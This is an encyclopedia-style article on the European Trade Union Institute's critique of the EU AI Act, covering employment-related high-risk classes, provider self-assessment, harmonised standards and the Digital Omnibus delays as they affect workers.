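# The European Trade Union Institute's critique of the EU AI Act and its effects on workers

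## The institute, its research and the law it criticises

The European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) is the Brussels research and training centre of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents national trade unions at EU level. Between 2021 and 2025 its researchers published a series of critiques of the AI Act, the regulation that sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the EU. Their main criticism was that the EU had regulated AI as a product for sale and had poorly protected workers when employers use AI to hire, schedule, monitor and dismiss them.

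Most of this work comes from Aída Ponce del Castillo, a researcher in the institute's Foresight Unit, which studies climate adaptation and new technologies. Her AI project began in 2017, when the ETUI started running courses on AI for trade unionists. Alongside the courses, she launched "AI Talks", a monthly series of online conversations with academics, and later drew on both for a book she edited, *Artificial intelligence, labour and society* (2024).

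The ETUI's authors write in their own names, while the ETUC adopts political positions. *Labour in the age of AI* (2020), by Ponce del Castillo, carries a notice that the views are the author's alone and not necessarily those of the ETUI or the members of its general assembly. The institute gets part of its money from the EU, whose laws its researchers criticise, and the 2024 book carries a similar disclaimer on the EU's behalf. An ETUI brief is therefore not a union position, but it is not disinterested either, since the institute exists to serve the labour movement. In her foreword to the 2024 book, Ponce del Castillo named that movement as the readership likely to gain most.

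### How the AI Act works

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is internal-market law. It rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace diverging national rules with common ones so that goods and services can circulate. Its second paragraph excludes measures on "the rights and interests of employed persons". Legislators relying on Article 114 can therefore regulate a hiring tool, but have much less room to regulate the relationship between the employer who uses the tool and the person it ranks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the Act's aims in its first recital, starting with the functioning of the internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI, followed by a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental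 rights.

Most duties under the Act fall on providers or deployers. A provider, in the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A software company that sells a program for ranking CVs is a provider, the employer who sorts applicants with it is a deployer, and the applicants are neither. The Act also covers providers outside Europe if they sell into the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

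Each party's duties depend on the system's risk class. Article 5 bans some practices, including the use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet set requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems carry almost no duties. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's AI Act*, a June 2024 article, adds a fifth level, "systemic risk", for some general-purpose models, the kind of model on which chatbots run.

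A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Point 4 of the annex concerns employment. Its first half covers systems for recruitment and selection, including those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The second half covers systems used to make decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance.

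The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* gives examples of high-risk systems. One is a shift scheduler in a retail or logistics company that ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and how often they decline shifts, then gives lower-ranked workers fewer and less predictable hours. Another is a ride-hailing platform that cuts a driver's pay rate when passenger ratings fall. The category also covers systems that manage self-employed people, such as a tutoring platform that suspends a teacher's account after three weeks with a score below four out of five. A courier company's parcel-tracking software is not on the list of high-risk uses, because any monitoring of staff is incidental. A program that only books interview slots is on the list but is exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs a narrow procedural task.

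Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to

- manage its risks over its whole life,
- examine the training data for bias,
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs,
- supply instructions for use,
- design the system so that people can oversee it,
- and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security.

In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, EU legislators named the dangers they had in mind: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. These are all faults in the system itself, and a shift scheduler could have none of them and still set an exhausting pace.

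The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements. Providers of employment systems do this themselves. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

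Employers, as deployers of high-risk systems, have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*, the Act does not affect existing duties to inform and consult under other EU or national law.

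### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 delay

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament settled its negotiating position in June 2023. The EU adopted the final text in spring 2024 and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Its rules were to take effect in stages. The bans came first, in February 2025, and the high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due on 2 August 2026.

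That August date no longer applies to employers, though older publications, including some by law firms and unions, still give it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider programme to simplify EU legislation. Parliament and Council reached a deal in May 2026, and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Under the amended Article 113 the high-risk rules for employment apply from 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Legislators justified the sixteen-month delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

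The amended Article 111 is less conspicuous than the delay but may matter more to workers. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, it may keep selling more with no additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A CV-ranking program launched in November 2027 could thus remain outside the high-risk rules for years. The article refers to "operators", which under the Act include deployers, so the exemption seems to cover employers as well. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but there is none for private employers. How long the exemption lasts will depend on how often vendors redesign their products and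 what regulators accept as a significant change.

Employers must still follow some rules in the meantime. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note for companies in Spain and Portugal, lists the bans in Article 5, the limits that EU data protection law places on fully automated decisions, collective agreements, and national duties in both countries to give workers' representatives information about algorithms.

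### The publications, 2020 to 2025

In February 2020, before the Commission had published a draft of the AI Act, Ponce del Castillo argued in *Labour in the age of AI* that the EU should govern AI through binding law. Organisations and companies had by then produced about 84 sets of ethical guidelines, which she considered too general to help a worker dealing with an actual system. She also argued that codes of conduct carried no sanctions, citing the Commission's 2008 code for nanotechnology research, which had led to no follow-up. She wanted technical standards limited to technical matters, because a small number of people draft them outside the democratic process.

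She argued that workers needed specific attention because they are subordinate to their employer. She cited a 2019 report in *The Verge* that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from a supervisor. She said future rules had to address seven matters: privacy, surveillance, the purpose of algorithms, the right to an explanation, safety around machines, workers' autonomy, and their ability to understand AI. She based this on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious and plausible harm before the science is certain. She defended it against the "innovation principle", which she said a group of chief executives invented in 2013 as a lobbying tool and which has no basis in the EU treaties.

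The EU met Ponce del Castillo's first demand by choosing binding rules, whereas most regulators elsewhere, Smuha observes, issued guidelines and recommendations. Ponce del Castillo's brief probably did not prompt this choice, because the leaked Commission paper it discussed already favoured legal requirements, though only for high-risk applications. Her seventh point had less success. The original Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. The duty also covers only people who operate and use AI systems on the company's behalf, which may not include a warehouse worker whose shifts are assigned by a program.

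In 2020 Ponce del Castillo still thought that updating existing legislation could give workers the protection they needed. The Commission's proposal changed her mind, and the later publications respond to the Act at its successive stages:

- In June 2021, two months after the proposal, Ponce del Castillo (2021), in *The AI Regulation*, called for a separate directive on AI in employment.
- Aude Cefaliello, also an ETUI researcher, and the labour lawyer Miriam Kullmann published *Offering false security* in the *European Labour Law Journal* in 2022, on the draft Act and workers' fundamental rights.
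- An ETUI policy brief of the same year assessed the rules on algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to direct and evaluate workers, in the Commission's draft directive on platform work.
- The 2024 book brought together twenty chapters by lawyers, sociologists and other specialists, with Ponce del Castillo's own opening chapter on precaution and human control.
- The June 2024 article published by Wolters Kluwer turned to the adopted text and looked for openings that workers' representatives could use.
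- In 2025 a chapter with Cambridge University Press took the analysis to an academic readership.
- An ETUI technical brief followed in the same year.

Nearly all of this research is legal and policy analysis. Its predictions come from comparing a draft or a statute with what workers need. Ponce del Castillo's 2021 claim that the proposal "stacks the deck in favour of tech providers" was a forecast based on a draft. The 2025 publications are also forecasts, at least where they concern the high-risk duties, because no employer has yet had to comply with those duties.

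In the book's opening chapter, Ponce del Castillo described four case studies: the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades in 2020; the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 parents of fraud; a French program that searches for undeclared swimming pools; and a Serbian welfare database, after whose introduction 34,686 people lost benefits. The harm in the Dutch and Serbian cases was grave. But none of the four is about an employer managing staff, and by her own description they include algorithms that are not AI. The workers in them are mainly professionals, such as teachers, land surveyors and social workers, whose judgement the system pushed aside. The cases are decent evidence that automated decisions go badly wrong when nobody can correct them, but weaker evidence about whether the Act would help in a warehouse or a call centre.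 The book's chapters on France, Italy, Spain and Sweden come closer to the workplace, but they cover social dialogue, collective bargaining and union influence in each country rather than the effects of the Act.

Some of the critique can be checked today by reading the Act, such as whether it obliges employers to consult workers or only to inform them. Researchers will have to wait until after December 2027 to start measuring whether employers watch their staff more closely as a result, and whether biased hiring tools pass the provider's own assessment. They will have to wait longer wherever an unchanged older system remains in use.

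## Whether risk classes protect workers

In her nine-page brief of June 2021, Ponce del Castillo objected to the risk classes at the centre of the Commission's proposal. Her call for a separate directive rested on five premises:

- AI systems used in employment are intrusive and have negative effects on workers.
- The proposal ignores what is specific to employment, including platform work.
- Because the proposal concentrates on high-risk uses, most uses count as low-risk and are in effect authorised without any evaluation.
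- High-risk uses are allowed too, once the provider has run its own internal checks against the requirements.
- The design therefore favours providers, when the priority should have been to protect citizens and workers.

The opening premise is too broad. Ponce del Castillo herself qualified it in the 2024 book, writing that AI could also improve working conditions and help prevent occupational risks, depending on how management organises the work around it.

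The claim that most uses escape evaluation is true of AI in general. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes most AI systems as posing limited to no risk. But the claim is much weaker for systems that manage people. The 2021 proposal already listed recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring as high-risk, and *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2025) finds that the adopted Act also classifies most work-related AI as high-risk. In a letter of June 2021, the ETUC (2021) asked for this classification for AI that affects workers' rights and working conditions, while the ETUI's researcher doubted that it would protect workers well.

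### Three systems under the adopted Act

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain dozens of workplace examples. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 for five weeks of consultation, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

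Take a program that scores CVs against a job description and passes the top five to a recruiter. It is high-risk, and the recruiter's freedom to overrule the ranking makes no difference, because classification depends on what the system is intended to do. Article 6(3) exempts systems on the high-risk list if they only

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished,
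- detect deviations from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it,
- or prepare for an assessment.

A program that extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database can use this exemption. Article 6(3) denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their ability to do a job. The CV scorer does this, so it does not qualify.

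A recruiter might instead paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude hiring, the European Commission considers hiring part of its intended purpose and the chatbot high-risk. If the provider does exclude hiring, an employer who still uses the chatbot to rank applicants may be changing its intended purpose. The employer can then become subject to the provider's obligations, the heaviest in the Act, without having developed the chatbot.

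A rota planner that uses only the hours when workers say they are available generally falls outside the high-risk list, while the shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality falls within it. The list covers task-allocation systems that use behaviour or personal traits, but not those that use only neutral facts such as availability, location or a forklift permit. The 2021 proposal would have covered both programs because it listed "task allocation" without qualification. Legislators later narrowed the wording to allocation based on individual behaviour or personal traits. This change moved the law away from the ETUI's position and made the complaint about unevaluated systems more accurate than it was in 2021.

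The distinction is better suited to preventing discrimination than exhaustion. Scheduling software that uses only workers' availability can still give someone a late shift followed by an early one, or spread twenty hours over six days, and the Act does not require the provider to test for this before sale. Availability is not always neutral either, because people who care for children or relatives tend to be available for fewer hours. The European Commission partly anticipates this problem by saying that neutral criteria must not serve as proxies for nationality or ethnicity, or fall under EU equality law.

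A planner could also fall back into the high-risk class if its decisions affect the terms of a working relationship. The adopted text covers such decisions, which the 2021 proposal did not, and the Commission gives a significant change to regular working hours as an example. Moving a lunch break within a shift would not count. If the planner only follows fixed rules that people have written, it is probably not an AI system, and the Act would then not apply.

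Unlike the proposal, the adopted Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety reasons. Yusifli calls this exception a big loophole, because employers could collect data on workers' emotional states for a permitted purpose and then use it for something else. The European Commission points out that emotion recognition under the exception remains high-risk, so employers who rely on the exception still have duties under the Act.

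The definition of emotion recognition, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, leaves another gap because it covers only systems that work from biometric data. The Commission counts facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric, but not the content of typed text. Software that rates a call-centre agent's mood from their chat messages would therefore probably fall outside the ban, though it would be high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate the agent. However, Article 5 refers to inferring emotions and does not mention biometric data, so a court might read the ban more widely.

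The legal scholar Frank Pasquale's chapter on affective computing in the 2024 book discusses both manipulating workers' emotions and attributing emotions to them. The workplace ban covers only attribution. Article 5 also prohibits harmful manipulation by AI in general. Yusifli thinks courts could apply this to employers who use AI to steer workers subconsciously, but the provision was not written for the workplace.

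In another chapter of the book, Ponce del Castillo and Michele Molè call for a legal distinction between monitoring workers and surveilling them, which the Act does not make. Point 4 of Annex III covers systems that "monitor and evaluate" performance and behaviour, which the Act allows if they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission reads "and" as "or", which enlarges the class in workers' favour. But it also includes "engagement with trade unions" among the behaviours that such a system might monitor, and says that other laws determine whether the monitoring is legal. Article 5 bans AI that infers union membership from biometric data. An employer who tracked union activity through emails or calendars would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only data protection or labour law could prohibit the tracking.

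### Who checks the system

The provider of a CV scorer assesses its own product through a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Legislators kept this arrangement from the 2021 proposal, so Ponce del Castillo's objection to it still applies.

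The provider also makes the initial decision on whether its system is high-risk. It defines the intended purpose and judges whether one of the conditions in Article 6(3) applies. If one does, the European Commission explains, the system is exempt even though certain risks might remain, and nobody separately assesses whether it is dangerous. The 2021 proposal that Ponce del Castillo criticised had no such exemption, so the adopted Act gives providers more discretion in this respect.

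The exemption has some safeguards. The Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where employers can look it up before buying. National market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they typically act after the product is on sale. *The European Union's AI Act*, a Cambridge University Press handbook chapter from outside the labour movement, similarly concludes that the Act delegates critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective means of redress.

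The brief's last premise is that all this favours providers, but that depends on what they are compared with. Providers carry most of the Act's duties, and the European Union described the compliance burden as heavier than expected in the recitals to the 2026 amendment. They have less freedom than they would in an unregulated market, but a good deal more than makers of products that an outside body must certify, because a provider can still be the only one to check its own compliance before sale.

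Self-assessment is also limited because the provider does not know the workplace where its system will run. Cefaliello and Kullmann (2022) took up this problem in *Offering false security*, which examines where the draft AI Act overlaps with non-discrimination law and occupational health and safety law. The Commission had promised that the Act would be consistent with existing EU law, including social legislation. Cefaliello and Kullmann argued that true consistency means applying the Act in a way that still allows EU labour law to fulfil its purpose, so providers should respect labour law throughout development.

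Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety, employers must assess the risks in their own workplaces and adapt the work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotony and the effects of a predetermined work rate. The provider of an AI system can foresee some of these risks, and the adopted Act requires it to consider risks to health, but it cannot know how many breaks a particular warehouse allows or how many of the staff have bad backs. An employer who takes the CE marking as proof that a system is safe for its staff has the false security that the article's title refers to. The employer must still assess the risks, but the Act contains little to remind employers of this duty.

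### Precaution as an alternative

In the opening chapter of the 2024 book, Ponce del Castillo went further and questioned whether risk control suits AI at all. Regulators of established technologies assess a risk and then keep exposure below an acceptable level. To do this they need quantitative data and a reasonably complete list of possible consequences. They have neither for a new and fast-changing technology, and if they wait until they do, correcting its course becomes slower and more expensive. She therefore wanted governance to begin earlier, based on the precautionary principle and human control over automated systems.

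Ponce del Castillo accepted that the precautionary principle should not cover dangers of limited plausibility. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2000, authorities may invoke the principle only after they have identified potentially adverse effects, evaluated the available scientific data and established the extent of the scientific uncertainty. She presented it partly as a fallback, for use if the AI Act fails to protect people because of its design, weak enforcement or too much uncertainty.

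Applying the precautionary principle to work raises two difficulties. First, the EU treaties set out the principle for environmental policy, and the courts extended it to public health. It might plausibly cover the effects of constant scoring on workers' mental health, but it is much less clear that it would cover an unfair ranking or dismissal. Second, data about AI at work often already exist, so the uncertainty is not scientific. A delivery platform has records of how many accounts its system has suspended and whose they were, but couriers and labour inspectors do not. For harms of this kind, a duty to disclose would help more than a principle for acting under uncertainty. Ponce del Castillo wanted precaution formally included in AI governance, but left detailed procedures for particular settings to be developed later. The chapter therefore does not specify when an inspector should stop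 a scheduling system.

To account for new risks, the Act requires the European Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year and allows it to add uses without a full legislative procedure. The Commission can also remove uses or change the conditions for exemption.

Her gravest example of harm that came to light late is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An algorithm scored claims using historical data and treated a second nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. The false accusations went on for several years from 2012, and about 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, which in some cases led to unemployment, bankruptcy or divorce. The media reported on the system only in 2020.

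Human review did not prevent the damage, so a recruiter may not reliably correct a CV scorer either. But the case is weak evidence that risk classes overlook dangerous systems, since Annex III now lists AI that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. It is stronger evidence against self-assessment, because an authority that develops such a system for itself is both provider and deployer, and under the Act it would check its own work. The scale of the harm does not carry over to workplaces, however, because a tax authority acts under public law on hundreds of thousands of households, while an employer's power rests on a contract that unions or works councils may be able to contest.

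### Proportionality, other laws and the national "ceiling"

The European Commission defends the risk classes as proportionate, because listing specific uses keeps the rules targeted and spares most AI systems unnecessary burdens, while Article 6(3) adjusts the result case by case. This argument is convincing for a program that allocates desks or books interviews, but less so for rota planners. The duties under the Act that apply to a rota planner depend on its input data, even though two planners with different inputs may affect a worker's week in the same way.

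Another reply is that a system outside the high-risk class is still subject to other laws. Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, and the Working Time Directive in principle entitles workers to eleven hours' rest a day, even when software draws up the rota. The phrase "de facto authorised" in the 2021 brief was therefore an overstatement. But the European Commission justifies the Act by saying that existing legislation is insufficient for the specific challenges of AI, which weakens the case for relying on that legislation for the systems the Act leaves alone. The GDPR may also change. *Everywhere at Once*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post about the Commission's wider Omnibus proposals, covers their effect on the GDPR and describes both the GDPR and the Act as rooted in a consumer-oriented logic.

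The Act as proposed in April 2021 could have weakened these other laws. On the day the Commission published the proposal, De Stefano (2021) warned in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* that it could become a "ceiling" for labour protection instead of a "floor". De Stefano, a labour lawyer at Osgoode Hall in Canada, is not an ETUI author, and he agreed with classing AI at work as high-risk. But he worried that the proposal seemed to assume employers could use any system that met its requirements. Several member states ban or severely limit technological monitoring of workers, often requiring employers to involve unions or works councils first, and Spain had just introduced rules on algorithmic transparency at work. When the EU harmonises rules for the internal market, member states generally cannot add stricter ones on the same matter, so a company could have argued that a national limit on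 monitoring software obstructed trade in a product that EU law allowed.

Legislators responded by adding Article 2(11) to the proposal. It lets the EU and member states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI, and encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. This largely removes the limit on stricter national rules. The article refers to employers' use of AI, so a country could probably forbid employers to score applicants with it, but might not be able to make software companies submit their scoring programs to an outside assessor.

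A smaller objection from De Stefano concerns the people who oversee high-risk systems. A leaked draft of the proposal said they must be able to disregard a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission dropped these words before publication, and Article 14 of the adopted Act does not restore them. A supervisor who overrules the software must rely on national employment law for protection if the employer retaliates.

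Article 2(11) permits better protection but does not create any. In Spain it preserves existing rules, but in a country with no legislation or collective agreement on AI at work it changes nothing until somebody adopts one. Yusifli similarly argues that the effect of the Act's transparency duties depends heavily on labour law and on how well workers are organised, both of which vary widely between countries, industries and companies.

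## Technical standards and who writes them

The Act gives providers few specific criteria for assessing their own CV-ranking programs. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but sets no figure and prescribes no test. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which private organisations write.

Natalia Giorgi examined this arrangement from a union perspective in chapter 10 of the 2024 book edited by Ponce del Castillo. The book's list of contributors describes her as a project officer at the ETUC who handles digitalisation and AI and works on projects to strengthen workers' representation in standard-setting. She is not an ETUI researcher. Her argument that unions should have more say over standards also supports the purpose of her own job. Her chapter analyses the Commission's 2021 proposal, but standards have the same role in the final Act.

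### From the legal requirement to the sale

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by putting essential requirements in legislation and leaving the technical detail to standards. For a recruitment system, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The Act sets a general requirement, such as managing the system's risks or examining its training data for bias.
2. The Commission requests standards. In May 2023 it sent request M/593 to two standards bodies: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission sent M/593 a year before the EU adopted the Act, to save time, and replaced it in 2025 with a request based on the final text.
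3. Experts draft the standards in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts, collect public comments on the draft in an "enquiry", and then normally vote on the final version.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard. If it accurately reflects the Act, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union.
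5. A provider that follows the standard now benefits from the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.
6. The provider completes its self-assessment, applies the CE marking and sells the program.

The fifth step shifts the burden of proof. A provider that would otherwise have to show that its own methods satisfy the Act can build its program to the harmonised standard, and the authorities must then show that the program falls short. Standards are voluntary, but Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at Télécom Paris, argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that companies can hardly avoid them in practice, because any other route costs more and takes longer.

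In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a European harmonised standard formed part of EU law even though a private organisation had written it. The case involved a supply contract between two companies that referred to a national standard for construction products, which was based on the harmonised one. The Court reasoned that the harmonised standard was a necessary measure for implementing an EU directive, that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored its drafting, and that it had legal effects only once the Commission had published a reference to it.

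Giorgi therefore considers the committee's membership important. If industry decides the content of such standards, she argues, private actors with a financial interest in the result become responsible for protecting the public interest.

### How far the Commission controls the content

The European Commission says it exercises control before, during and after the drafting of standards. It was replying to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Even after publication, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard, and the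 Commission may then withdraw the standard's reference.

The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, although it had no plans to do so when it replied. It cannot interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements, which limits its control wherever the Act leaves a choice open. For example, if a CV-ranking program recognises 90 per cent of suitable men but only 80 per cent of suitable women, somebody has to decide whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable and whether this is the right gap to measure. The experts in JTC 21 can settle these questions about discrimination in the standard or leave them to the provider.

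The second outcome could easily be worse for applicants, which is the best argument for precise standards. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards calls for clear wording and reproducible tests, which would give a labour inspector or a union's expert something definite to check. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues from the companies' side that standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice.

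### Industry, unions and the national vote

Giorgi describes European standard-setting as dominated by industry. She cites a 2015 independent review for the Commission, which called industry the "core element" of the system. Large companies benefit directly from standards and can pay staff to work on them, while unions get no financial return to offset the cost. However, the review covers standard-setting in general and appeared six years before JTC 21 existed.

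The European Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on JTC 21. The ETUC chaired the group that ran the survey, so the figure is unlikely to be industry propaganda. But "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check because the Commission has no official figures on the experts' affiliations, the committee's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, and the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's employers. A headcount is also a poor guide to who has time to write the text.

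The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role, since companies have the technical expertise and are the main users of standards. The ETUC partly agrees. In the August issue of its *STAND Newsletter* (2025), it called technical standard-setting an activity "primarily for business and by business" and asked that others be able to take part when the subject requires it.

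The complaint about voting rights is stronger. Only national standards bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, requires the European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the representation of all relevant stakeholders. It gives the ETUC access to the technical committees and EU funding, but not a vote. To influence a vote, unions have to persuade the national bodies from inside. In a January presentation to CEN and CENELEC officers, the ETUC pointed out that it does not have 34 experts, one for each national member (ETUC 2026). It can submit a formal opinion on a standard, but said that this right has "limited teeth" and that it rarely uses it.

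Money is part of the difficulty. The ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, of which AI is only one part. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives €1.37 million.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the overdue AI standards by allowing JTC 21 to publish a standard without a final vote if the enquiry result was positive. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This made comments less valuable, at least temporarily, because an organisation without a vote could have to wait a whole edition of the standard for an answer. The same package called for small drafting groups of "already active experts", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Such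 groups favour organisations that could already afford to attend.

The ETUC has nevertheless worked within JTC 21 throughout. It has chaired the committee's task group on inclusiveness since the group began in January 2023, and it coordinates a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In June 2025 its AI standardisation task force met to prepare comments on the drafts for risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The ETUC attended the committee's plenary in Copenhagen that November. In 2026 it proposed additional guidance on mitigating bias for another draft, prEN 18283, which is directly relevant to recruitment software. The published accounts list meetings and submissions but do not identify any clause that changed as a result, so the ETUC's influence is difficult to judge.

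### International standards and the limits of design rules

Giorgi's third objection is to standards written outside Europe's rules on participation. CEN and CENELEC can adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which do not have to involve unions or follow EU policy. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33 per cent of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73 per cent of CENELEC's from IEC. Giorgi wanted unions consulted on which AI standards Europe adopts and on their content.

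In the most important case so far, the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because it is based on a different understanding of risk. JTC 21 wrote a European standard instead. Giorgi was right that an international standard might not fit EU law, but in this case the Commission caught the problem. The Commission still prefers international standards where they fit, so her request for consultation remains relevant.

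Giorgi's last objection would stand even if unions had a vote in every committee. Standards govern how a provider designs and develops a system, but harm at work depends largely on how an employer uses it. One employer might use a CV-ranking program to decide which applications a recruiter reads first, while another might use the same program to reject everyone below a certain score. Giorgi therefore wants workers' representatives to scrutinise AI systems in the workplace through their existing rights to information, consultation and participation, and says standards will not achieve this.

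Under the Commission's own checklist, the requirements in standards should concern the product and its properties, not a company's competence or resources, which supports her account of what standards cover. Gornet and Maxwell reach a similar conclusion from outside the labour movement. They argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and a judge has to decide them, though they think standards can encourage good practice.

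Giorgi regards legislation and collective bargaining as the proper means of dealing with working conditions, and does not ask unions to press for standards on the use of AI at work. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, likewise insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining. Unions thus want more influence over standards while keeping their scope narrow. These aims are compatible because a design standard can affect workers without mentioning them, for instance by determining which biases a provider has to test for.

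### Where the standards stand in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt the standards, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. They missed that deadline, and a private committee's slow progress helped delay legal protection for workers. Giorgi did not discuss this consequence of relying on standards.

The quality management standard, drafted as prEN 18286, is finished. National bodies held a formal vote on it, so the October 2025 shortcut did not apply. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and the publication of its reference in the Official Journal to 14 October. Providers that follow it can therefore already rely on a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers how they organise development, documentation and controls.

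The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was still a draft in the autumn. The German standards body, DIN, was collecting comments on it until 11 November and selling copies from €173.40, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). This standard will matter more to applicants and employees because it supports Article 9, which requires the provider to identify and reduce the dangers of the system itself. For now, the maker of a CV-ranking program can gain a presumption that its company procedures are sound, but not that it has dealt adequately with the program's risks.

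### The forklift brake

Changes to the rules for machinery raise the question of what standards can do without legislation behind them. Under the original Act, AI that served as a safety component in certain machines was high-risk and had to meet the Act's requirements directly. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) ended this direct application to machinery because legislators wanted to avoid overlapping rules for manufacturers. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

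In an article for Social Europe, the ETUC illustrated its objection with an imagined warehouse accident. A forklift has an AI system that should detect an imminent collision and trigger the emergency brake. The AI fails to detect a colleague who suddenly appears from behind some boxes, and only the driver's braking prevents a collision. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because there is no record. The ETUC blames the change on lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and says that the Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The amendment's recitals support the second claim by listing provisions that let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality procedures.

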